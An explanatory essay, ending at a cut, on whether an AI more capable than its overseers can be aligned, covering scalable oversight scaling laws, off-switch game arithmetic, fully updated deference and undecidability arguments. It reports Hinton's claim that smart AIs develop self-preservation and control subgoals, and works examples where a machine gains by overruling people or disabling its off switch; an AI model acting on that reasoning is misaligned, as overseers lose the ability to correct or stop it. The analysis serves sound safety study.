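# Can an AI more capable than its overseers be aligned, and will less careful systems outpace it?

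## What is being asked, and why has it been doubted?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned when it tries to do what its overseers want, even when they cannot check it. An overseer is anyone who judges, trains or corrects the system: a person, an organisation, or a weaker AI working on their behalf. Several companies now aim to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. One doubt about this project is that no overseer can align a system more capable than itself. The other is that, even if somebody can, developers who don't try to align their systems will outcompete those who do.

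Alignment is different from control, which is the overseers' ability to stop, correct or restrict a system, whatever it is trying to do. A conscientious surgeon is aligned with an anaesthetised patient who has no control over the operation. Similarly, an aligned AI could be impossible for anyone to switch off, and a hostile one could be kept harmless by restrictions that hold. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" to mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which might happen if they could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for defining a system's purpose, building the system,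 verifying that it works as specified, and assessing the risk of losing control of it. A developer can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, for example by correctly verifying that a system works as specified when the specified purpose is wrong.

### Two doubts and three claims

Either doubt could be right even if the other is wrong. Suppose that alignment is impossible beyond some level of capability, and that a single world laboratory, with no rivals and no deadline, builds a superintelligence without cutting corners. The system would still not try to do what anyone wants. Now suppose that a reliable method exists but adds a year to every project. That year is part of the alignment tax, which is the capability, time or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. A company that spends the extra year may finish after a rival that didn't, in which case the method would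 have made no difference. If both doubts are right, the problem is worse, because the only careful course is not to build the system at all, and a market has no way of rewarding that.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, thinks competition is already changing how AI developers behave. In a podcast interview recounted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he describes Anthropic, an AI company founded by researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns, as "caught in a bind". He says it must raise money to keep up with its competitors, which makes it hard to keep to its original purpose. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks goes further and likens this competition to natural selection.

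The claim that people can't align a superintelligence could mean three things. The first is that it is impossible *in principle*, whatever methods anyone invents. Only something like a mathematical proof could establish this, and one working example would refute it. The second is that people cannot do it *with known methods*. Experiments bear on this claim, and next year's experiments may overturn it. In 1900 nobody knew how to build an aeroplane, though it was clear from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The third is that developers *will not* do it under competition. This is a prediction about firms and governments, and the evidence for it lies in incentives, laws and past conduct. The International AI Safety Report found, according to Inside Privacy, that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, which supports the second claim but has no bearing on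 the first.

Another question is how much alignment is enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range rather than a single point. An AI whose values fell within that range would, in expectation, be no worse than a future run by other people. Proving that nobody can align an AI *perfectly* would therefore not prove that disaster will follow. Someone would still have to show that nobody can get close enough, and Grace admits that nobody knows how close that is. This seems right, but it helps the optimist less than it might appear to, because a developer who doesn't know where the threshold lies can't tell whether a given system has met it.

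### How a model learns, and from whom

Developers train current models in two broad stages. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuations more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no settled tendency to help anyone. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions or carries out tasks, a judge scores the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as tests that a computer program must pass. Nobody writes down the finished system's goals. Training strengthens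 whatever the judge scores highly, which matches what the overseer wants only as far as the judge can tell whether a result is what the overseer wants. If an argument is too long or too technical for the judge to follow, the judge will give a correct version and a merely convincing one the same score.

Grace names two ways a trained system's values could differ from the intended ones. The system may fit the finite set of training examples but diverge elsewhere. Or training may produce a system that understands its situation and only behaves as though it had the intended values until it is free to act on others. If developers can avoid the second, she expects the remaining difference to be very small. She draws a comparison with machine-made pictures of faces. A person listing the parts of a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a network that has learned from many photographs almost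 never does. The comparison works better for values that people can recognise on sight than for the case at issue here, because anyone can spot a missing nose, and the worry is about outputs whose faults no available judge can spot. Methods that would let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system are called scalable oversight. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models supervision as a game between a person and an AI, traces the problem back to 2016.

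### Measuring the gap

How far a system exceeds its overseer at the tasks in question is the capability gap. One way of putting a number on it comes from chess, where the Elo system gives every player a rating and the difference *d* between two ratings predicts how the stronger one will do:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For equal players *d* is zero and the formula gives 0.5. With a gap of 400 rating points, the power of ten is 0.1, and 1 divided by 1.1 is 0.91, so the stronger player can expect to score 91% of the points. A gap of 200 gives 76% and a gap of 100 gives 64%. A party 100 rating points behind can therefore still expect more than a third of the points, and one 400 behind can expect about one in eleven.

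Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the formula to supervision by having a "Guard" model try to catch or contain a "Houdini" model in several games. They distinguish a model's general rating from its rating at a particular game, because general ability helps more in some games than in others. For a gap of 400 points in general rating, they calculate that oversight built up in steps through intermediate systems would succeed 9.4% of the time in one game and 51.7% in another. They also find that extra ability can stop helping. In a game where players take turns counting towards 21, models improve only until they discover the winning strategy. Similarly, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw. Much therefore depends on whether checking an AI's work has such a ceiling, which an overseer could reach, or is more like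 chess, where better players have kept appearing.

By late 2026 models exceed their overseers at some tasks and trail them at others. In the 19 November issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the newest models' scores on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The index ranks models against one another, so it is weak evidence of how they compare with people. More direct evidence is AI systems' progress on conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, which Hinton cites in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. People can often check a proof that they could not have found, though, so they may still be able to judge mathematics that is beyond their own ability to produce. Evidence from other areas is more mixed. Zvi sees little improvement in AI persuasion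 during 2026. He also reports that on an Anthropic test of taste in safety research, with a shortcut removed, scores have been declining, in some cases to below chance. This may only mean that the models and the people who wrote the answers disagree about research. He thinks that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

### From Wiener to Good

The expectation that machines would escape human control is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing said little about how this would happen. The mathematician Norbert Wiener said much more in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he described checkers programs that compared the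 games they had won with the games they had lost and adjusted their own strategy. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

Wiener worried mainly about speed. He conceded that people might, in principle, always come to understand what their machine was doing, but they might do so years after it had finished. He argued that an off switch would not solve this, because the owner also needs to know when to press it. He compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. His industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximise output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people cannot step in once such a process is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine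 is the purpose which we really desire". These problems do not require a superintelligence, and Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. But his passage on slavery comes close to the modern doubt. He wrote that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their duller Roman owners.

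Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and late in life Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified".

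That verdict is a fair description of the computers of 1981, but they exceeded people at very little besides arithmetic and record-keeping, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about machines that exceed people generally. Samuel's 1960 argument fits a program whose rules a person has written out. His own checkers player was a partial exception, since it adjusted how much weight to give each feature of a position, and current models are much larger exceptions. People still choose the data, the algorithm and the judge, so in a sense nothing comes out that they did not put in, but they can't tell from those choices what will come out. Hinton now locates the danger in the subsidiary intentions. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that any sufficiently smart AI will develop two subgoals,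 staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any task people might give it.

The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make,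 provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*. This condition relies on the machine to solve the problem of control, but an overseer can trust a machine's advice about how to restrain it only if the machine is already trying to do what the overseer wants, so alignment would have to come first. Good had recognized this in a 1959 lecture, excerpted by Stafforini, where he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings".

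### Has a less capable party ever directed a more capable one?

The most familiar current version of this doubt is Hinton's. He said in Las Vegas that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. On the later podcast, he asked the host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many cases he knew of in which a much less smart thing controls a much smarter one, and Kantrowitz answered "Zero."

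The claim that only babies direct someone more capable than themselves is too strong if taken literally. People often direct others who are far more capable at the task. A patient who can't name the bones in her foot decides whether a surgeon operates on it. Company founders instruct tax lawyers whose memos they can't follow, and ministers overrule epidemiologists. Economists study such arrangements as principal–agent problems. Experts sometimes cheat their clients, but the arrangements mostly work.

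They hold for reasons that have little to do with the client's own understanding. A client can get a second opinion from an equally able expert who has no stake in the first one's advice. Courts, licensing bodies and concern for reputation deter cheating. A layman can eventually see many of the results, such as whether the foot stops hurting. The expert is also a human being with roughly human wants, and other people are more capable in most other fields. Grace argues that even quite evil people seldom do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. She suspects that such incentives would keep fewer advanced AIs than people in line, though still some.

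The strength of the analogy depends on how many of these supports would still exist with AI. A second opinion would have to come from another AI of similar ability, possibly with the same training and the same faults. Visible results help people judge the treatment of a foot, but help much less with a plan whose effects unfold over twenty years. Law and reputation restrain someone who has a career to lose. The example of the client and the expert shows that being less intelligent does not by itself determine whether an overseer can succeed, because institutions and the size of the gap also matter. It does not show that people could direct a superintelligence. Hinton allows for the size of the gap by saying "much smarter".

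The remaining claim is that no party has ever directed another that was much more capable at nearly everything and had no equals to keep it in check. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence because humanity has never met such a party. Other animals have met us, and their experience is not encouraging, but they didn't design humans or choose what we were rewarded for as we grew up, as developers do with their models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, relied on this difference in his reply to Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he proposed building systems that can only pursue set objectives within fixed guardrails, which would work as instincts do in animals. His examples include not swinging a kitchen knife near people, empathy, and subservience to humans. The knife rule is easy to state and test, but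 empathy brings back the earlier difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether the system has it.

Hinton does not conclude that the case is hopeless. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, and he told Zhao (2025) that evolution makes the exception work for mothers. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* objects that self-preservation will win when it conflicts with care, because care would be only a preference from training, while the system would reason its way to self-preservation. That does not follow. On Hinton's account, an AI would want to survive because survival serves the goals it already has. If one of those goals is the welfare of people, surviving at their expense would defeat the purpose. The harder problem is whether training can instil that goal at all.

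The baby in Hinton's example also has less control than his wording suggests. It cries, and its mother responds because she cares about it, but it cannot stop, correct or restrict her. She is aligned with the baby without being under its control, and she decides what the crying means and what would be good for the child.

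## What does it mean to do what people want when they cannot grasp the options?

Alignment concerns what the overseers want, and for most tasks that is clear enough. Someone who asks for a cheaper flight can tell afterwards whether she got one. What she wants is much less clear when a machine has options for which she has no concepts. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, thinks this would be the normal situation with a superintelligence. No human can describe an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer supposes instead that ants had somehow aligned human beings with the ants' interests.

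He sets aside whether anyone could bring this about and whether the humans would comply, and he assumes the ants' brains stay as they are. The humans count as aligned only if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than look after them by human standards. This is because people who talk about aligning AI usually expect to tell it, in one way or another, what matters.

### Humans in the service of ants

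Conitzer makes the argument through seven short memoirs by imagined ant-aligned humans. On the simplest reading, doing what the ants want means doing what they would ask for. The humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, and find it deeply satisfying. Then the ants start dying of a disease. Ants have no concept of infection, so none of the humans' tasks addresses the disease, and the humans carry on with those tasks while the colonies collapse.

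Conitzer loosens the restriction in several ways, but each version still limits the humans to what the ants can understand, which rules out the treatment that might have saved them. In one memoir the humans may study the world in their spare time, and they identify the fungus responsible, but they may still perform only their old tasks. In another they may tell the ants what they have learned but may not intervene, much as some researchers propose building AI that only answers questions. They can convey where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease. Elsewhere they may act on their theories as long as the ants can recognise each action. Steering infected ants away from the colony helps for a while, but the humans may not use an antifungal, and many colonies die.

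The alternative is to give the humans a goal, such as the ants' welfare, and leave the means to them. In the memoir about this approach, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to the ants and spear them, usually before they harm the colony. Badly chosen measures of success are a familiar problem in AI, but in the usual stories people could have foreseen the result. The ants could not have anticipated an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards. A better measure might not help either. If the humans decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, they would be applying a human theory of what is good for ants.

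In another memoir, humans directly protect what ants care about. The Ant Hill is sacred and the humans may not alter it, but they may do as they like with everything else. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to defend the ants against disease, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. The ants are safe, but they can't colonize space even if they might have liked to, because a colony there would need a slightly different hill, which the rule forbids.

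This leaves idealised preference, or what the ants *would* want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the ants' behaviour, since asking them has proved pointless. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. Ants that could understand such options would be different creatures, and it is not obvious why those creatures' preferences should decide what happens to the actual ants.

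How far this applies to people depends on how much we would resemble ants. People have language and can learn, and many of the things they care about are outcomes rather than methods. A patient who can't follow the pharmacology still knows she wants to live. A superintelligence could therefore use methods nobody understands and still describe the results in terms people can judge, such as how many die and who decides what. This stops working when an option changes the things those terms refer to, as when a treatment keeps someone alive but alters her in ways she has no concept of.

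Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat more capable than us, so that people could still usefully weigh in with a lot of effort and help. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing significant lies beyond human understanding, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuition for quantum physics after a century. The example also supports the opposite view, since physicists use the theory very successfully without that intuition. He suspects that many alignment researchers have in mind a more modest system, perhaps one that outpaces people at engineering but understands less in general, and he thinks their methods may be valuable for such a system.

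Another reply is to settle for one of the memoirs. Conitzer mentions it only briefly, but it seems a good one. He argues that although no reading of "what they want" is fully satisfactory, some can be far better than others. For example, safe ants that never leave Earth are better off than extinct ones. How much to leave to the machine may also depend on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong whatever anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, though Conitzer notes that those facts might make it right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. He calls the problem "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require resolving all of philosophy. He doesn't conclude that it is hopeless, since computer scientists often find decent solutions to problems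 they have given up on solving exactly.

### A machine that gains by letting people stop it

The council infers preferences from behaviour, which is close to what Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley has proposed for machines. The group has also proposed that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. She knows whether the action would be good for her, but the robot has only probabilities.

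Hinton's subgoal of staying alive gives a robot with a fixed goal a reason to disable its off switch. A robot that is uncertain what the human wants can have a reason to leave the switch working, because a rational human will stop an action only when it would be bad for her, and the robot also aims to avoid such actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

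Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the machine defers to an overseer who never makes mistakes, it gets the 10 whenever the action is good and 0 otherwise, which averages 7. Real overseers do make mistakes, so let *e* be the rate at which this one errs, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, and deferring yields

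7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the machine should consult even an overseer who is right only slightly more often than a coin flip.

Now suppose that the machine has learned more and puts the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05. Acting yields 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only if *e* is below about 9.5%. If the overseer is wrong one time in five, the less certain machine defers to her, because it expects 4.4 from deferring and 1 from acting. The more certain machine overrules her, even though her judgment is just as good, because it expects 7.4 from deferring and 8.5 from acting.

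In general, deferring is worthwhile only if the overseer's error rate is no higher than the expected harm of acting divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected benefit. As the machine becomes more confident that the action is good, the expected harm and this limit both shrink towards zero. A wider capability gap makes deferring harder to justify, because the machine becomes more confident and the overseer errs more often on questions that are harder for her. If the action is beyond her concepts altogether, her decision is no more informative than a coin toss, and at that 50% error rate neither machine defers.

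The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is then

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

where *s* measures how strongly her permission responds to the action's real value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. A surer machine has a smaller *σ*², and a very erratic overseer has a smaller *s*, so the pattern is the same as in the example. Their illustration is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler an off switch.

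Designers can't avoid this problem by keeping the machine permanently uncertain about what people want, because such a machine is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from, which suggests that it will be harder to create an incentive to defer in more complicated settings.

### When is it right to overrule an overseer?

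If the machine's probabilities are correct, overruling the overseer is good for her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one, and infers her preferences from them. At first the robot mostly obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. By then it does considerably better for her than a robot that always obeys. The paper also proves that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational.

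The danger is that the machine's model of her is wrong. Suppose it believes the action is good with probability 0.95 when the true figure is 0.7. Faced with the overseer who errs one time in five, it will act and get 1 on average, when deferring would have got 4.4. Its reasons for overruling her look the same to it as they would if it were right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extras. They recommend richer models and, for now, erring on the side of obedience. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), earlier work by the researcher Ryan Carey makes explicit that a machine with mistaken initial beliefs about people's rationality or values can resist correction within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

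There may also be no utility function for the machine to learn. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if he was right, designing a machine to be uncertain about which utility function a person has rests on the false assumption that the person has one. This is a more ordinary version of the council's difficulty, and it would arise even if the machine were no more capable than its overseer.

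A perfectly rational overseer would not remove the problem either, if the machine knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for, all combinations being equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are:

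| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair average 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since it at worst fails harmlessly, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. The assistant then bypasses her even though they want the same thing. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. They also show that giving her more information can make the assistant defer less.

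### Fully updated deference

A machine could come to know what people want, and the objection called fully updated deference starts from this possibility. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision, which the game's inventors call an important limitation. A capable machine could also watch people, read what they have written and ask them questions. *Updated deference* argues that such a machine would do better to avoid being shut down, learn its target from people, and pursue that target itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it already has a reason to protect itself.

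In the first example, the machine has an incentive to disable the switch. Deferring to the overseer who errs one time in five has an expected value of 4.4, while disabling the switch, finding out for certain whether the action is good, and only then deciding has an expected value of 7.

This problem is hard to fix. If designers make the machine believe that it can't learn anything about its target from human behaviour, it loses its reason to expect people to pursue that target well after shutting it down. If it can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it will average over the possibilities that remain and behave like a machine with a fixed goal. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences.

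Russell replied to the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He said that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero at the start, which they need not do. Even if they ruled out the true goal but allowed one that differed by 0.1%, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He added that continuing to observe is also an action, so the machine should ask permission to do it unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

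Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on a goal far from human values. With a perfect rule, people would never need to stop the machine, but they still couldn't stop it. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it back. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

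The arithmetic behind Russell's 99.9% is sound, because he measures the difference between the goals by how much value people lose. But it doesn't show that the mistakes designers actually make would be small by that measure, and leaving out one important feature could be a large mistake. So the objection seems to defeat the hope that uncertainty alone will keep a machine stoppable, though it doesn't show that the machine would do harm. People need the off switch only if the learning rule is bad, and in that case the machine has stopped deferring to them.

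It is also unclear how to apply either side's argument to current models. Astral Codex Ten observed in 2022 that the usual way of training neural networks has no natural place to install uncertainty about a goal. Russell accepted this for deep learning, but said future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

### Aligned, but beyond control

Designers could instead make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. The machine waits for permission no matter how sure it is, so learning more does not make it less deferential.

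A corrigible machine lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are separate properties and neither guarantees the other, so a machine that always obeys the off switch can still leave people worse off. His design guarantees that people won't lose on average, but only if the overseer stops the machine whenever stopping is better, given what she knows. An overseer who can't grasp the option has trouble meeting that condition.

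OpenAI, one of the companies building these systems, also distinguishes alignment from control. In a statement of 30 November 2026, it wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if the AI were "vastly beyond our understanding". It gave this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Even a perfectly aligned AI could leave people without control over their future. Alignment is about what a system tries to do. Most people want to keep some control, so an aligned AI would try to preserve it, but it might fail. Even if it stopped whenever people told it to, Wiener's difficulty with the off switch would remain, because the system might be unable to give them enough understanding to know when to press it. It can summarise its plans, but if the summary has to leave out most of what matters, the system's choice of what to include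 will largely determine whether people press the switch.

That is a loss of control without a failure of alignment, and it matters for at least two reasons. Nobody is likely to know that an AI is perfectly aligned, so control is useful as insurance in case it isn't. Many people also think it important that humans govern themselves, even if somebody else would do it better. OpenAI takes this view, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. People could also lose their influence gradually, without any misaligned AI, by handing over one decision after another.

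An aligned superintelligence could limit the loss by keeping to plans that people can follow, if they asked it to. People would then be like the ants whose humans may take only actions the ants recognise, and they would go without some equivalent of the antifungal. It might be reasonable to accept that, but they could not understand what they were giving up.

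## Do theorems about undecidability show that alignment is impossible?

Several researchers think they have a mathematical proof, or most of one, that alignment is impossible in principle. Their arguments draw on the theory of computation, in which mathematicians have proved that no computer, however fast, can do certain tasks. The best-known of these tasks is determining whether any given program will ever finish, which sounds much easier than determining whether an AI is aligned.

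### The halting problem and the harm-checker

It is often easy to tell whether a program will stop or run forever. It is harder for a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell in advance whether this program stops could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for well over two centuries.

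In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops for ever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will loop. The procedure would be wrong about this program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question about programs undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly for every program.

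Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can tell for every program whether it does. Rice's theorem therefore covers the question of whether a program will ever harm anybody, though not questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, prove the case of harm directly. Suppose that somebody has built a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people. Then:

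1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and does something harmful once *T* has finished.
3. If *T* finishes, the new program harms people. If *T* runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
4. Run the harm-checker on the new program. "Harmful" means that *T* stops on *I*, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.

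The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof establishes. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, so they have ruled out only a perfect filter. Under their definition, locking a machine in a vault forever doesn't count as containing it, because the vault also blocks its harmless actions.

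"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also concludes that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide which programs are superintelligent. The same reasoning would show that nobody can tell which programs play good chess. Yet people rate chess programs by having them play many games, and accept that the ratings will sometimes be slightly off.

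### Checking one program instead of all of them

The theorems rule out a single checker that works for all programs. A developer needs only one program that somebody can check, and can choose which one to build. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

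Undecidability is a property of infinite collections of programs, because a correct checker always exists for a single program and a single input. If the program is harmful, a checker that always prints "harmful" is correct, and if not, one that always prints "harmless" is. To know which of the two is correct, people need a proof or some other evidence about the program, and they can often get it.

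An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to support their argument illustrates this. Among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. Finding busy beavers is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best known five-state machine, discovered in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others remained unresolved. They reasoned that a superintelligence must be harder to inspect than these machines. In 2024, however, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the 1989 machine is the five-state busy beaver. The theorem didn't prevent this, though it meant that nobody could have guaranteed success in advance. The six-state problem is far harder, and the record holder that Alfonseca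 and colleagues cite writes more than 10^18267 symbols.

A particular method of proof can also fail on individual programs. For example, a program might search through every possible proof in some formal system of mathematics for a contradiction, and do harm if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program is harmless. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this program is harmless. A developer can avoid this problem by not building such a program.

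Choosing a single program doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because an AI that writes and runs code takes other programs as its input. The question of which requests would lead to harm can therefore be undecidable even for one fixed system. Web browsers face the same problem because they run scripts written by strangers. Their makers protect the user's files by leaving out the operations a script would need to delete them, without trying to predict what each script will do.

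Alfonseca and colleagues rule out this solution by assuming that the superintelligence has at least one operation that harms humans. They reason that a machine must be able to affect the world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They add that formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. These points are serious, but they are engineering judgments that the theorem does not establish.

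Developers can also let the checker answer "don't know" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and run only the programs it labels safe. Such a checker can be right every time it answers "safe" or "unsafe". For halting, a simple version would answer "stops" whenever every loop in a program has a fixed number of repetitions, and "don't know" otherwise. It would reject many programs that do stop. For AI the loss might be much greater, because the rejected systems could include the most capable ones, and that loss would be part of the alignment tax.

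Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no method of checking sufficiently general systems can be always right, always conclusive and always reasonably quick. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know", for example, is not always conclusive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but he uses the term for systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves without limit.

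He also considers the reply that real computers are finite, so someone could in principle check every case. He accepts this for one fixed, finite system, but cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can certify a property across *all* possible finite systems. This again moves from one system to all systems, and a developer who knows which hardware the system will run on doesn't need a certificate that covers them all. His better argument is that even for a fixed system, a complete check can take impossibly long, as it would for chess, which by his figure has about 10^44 positions.

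### Systems that rewrite themselves

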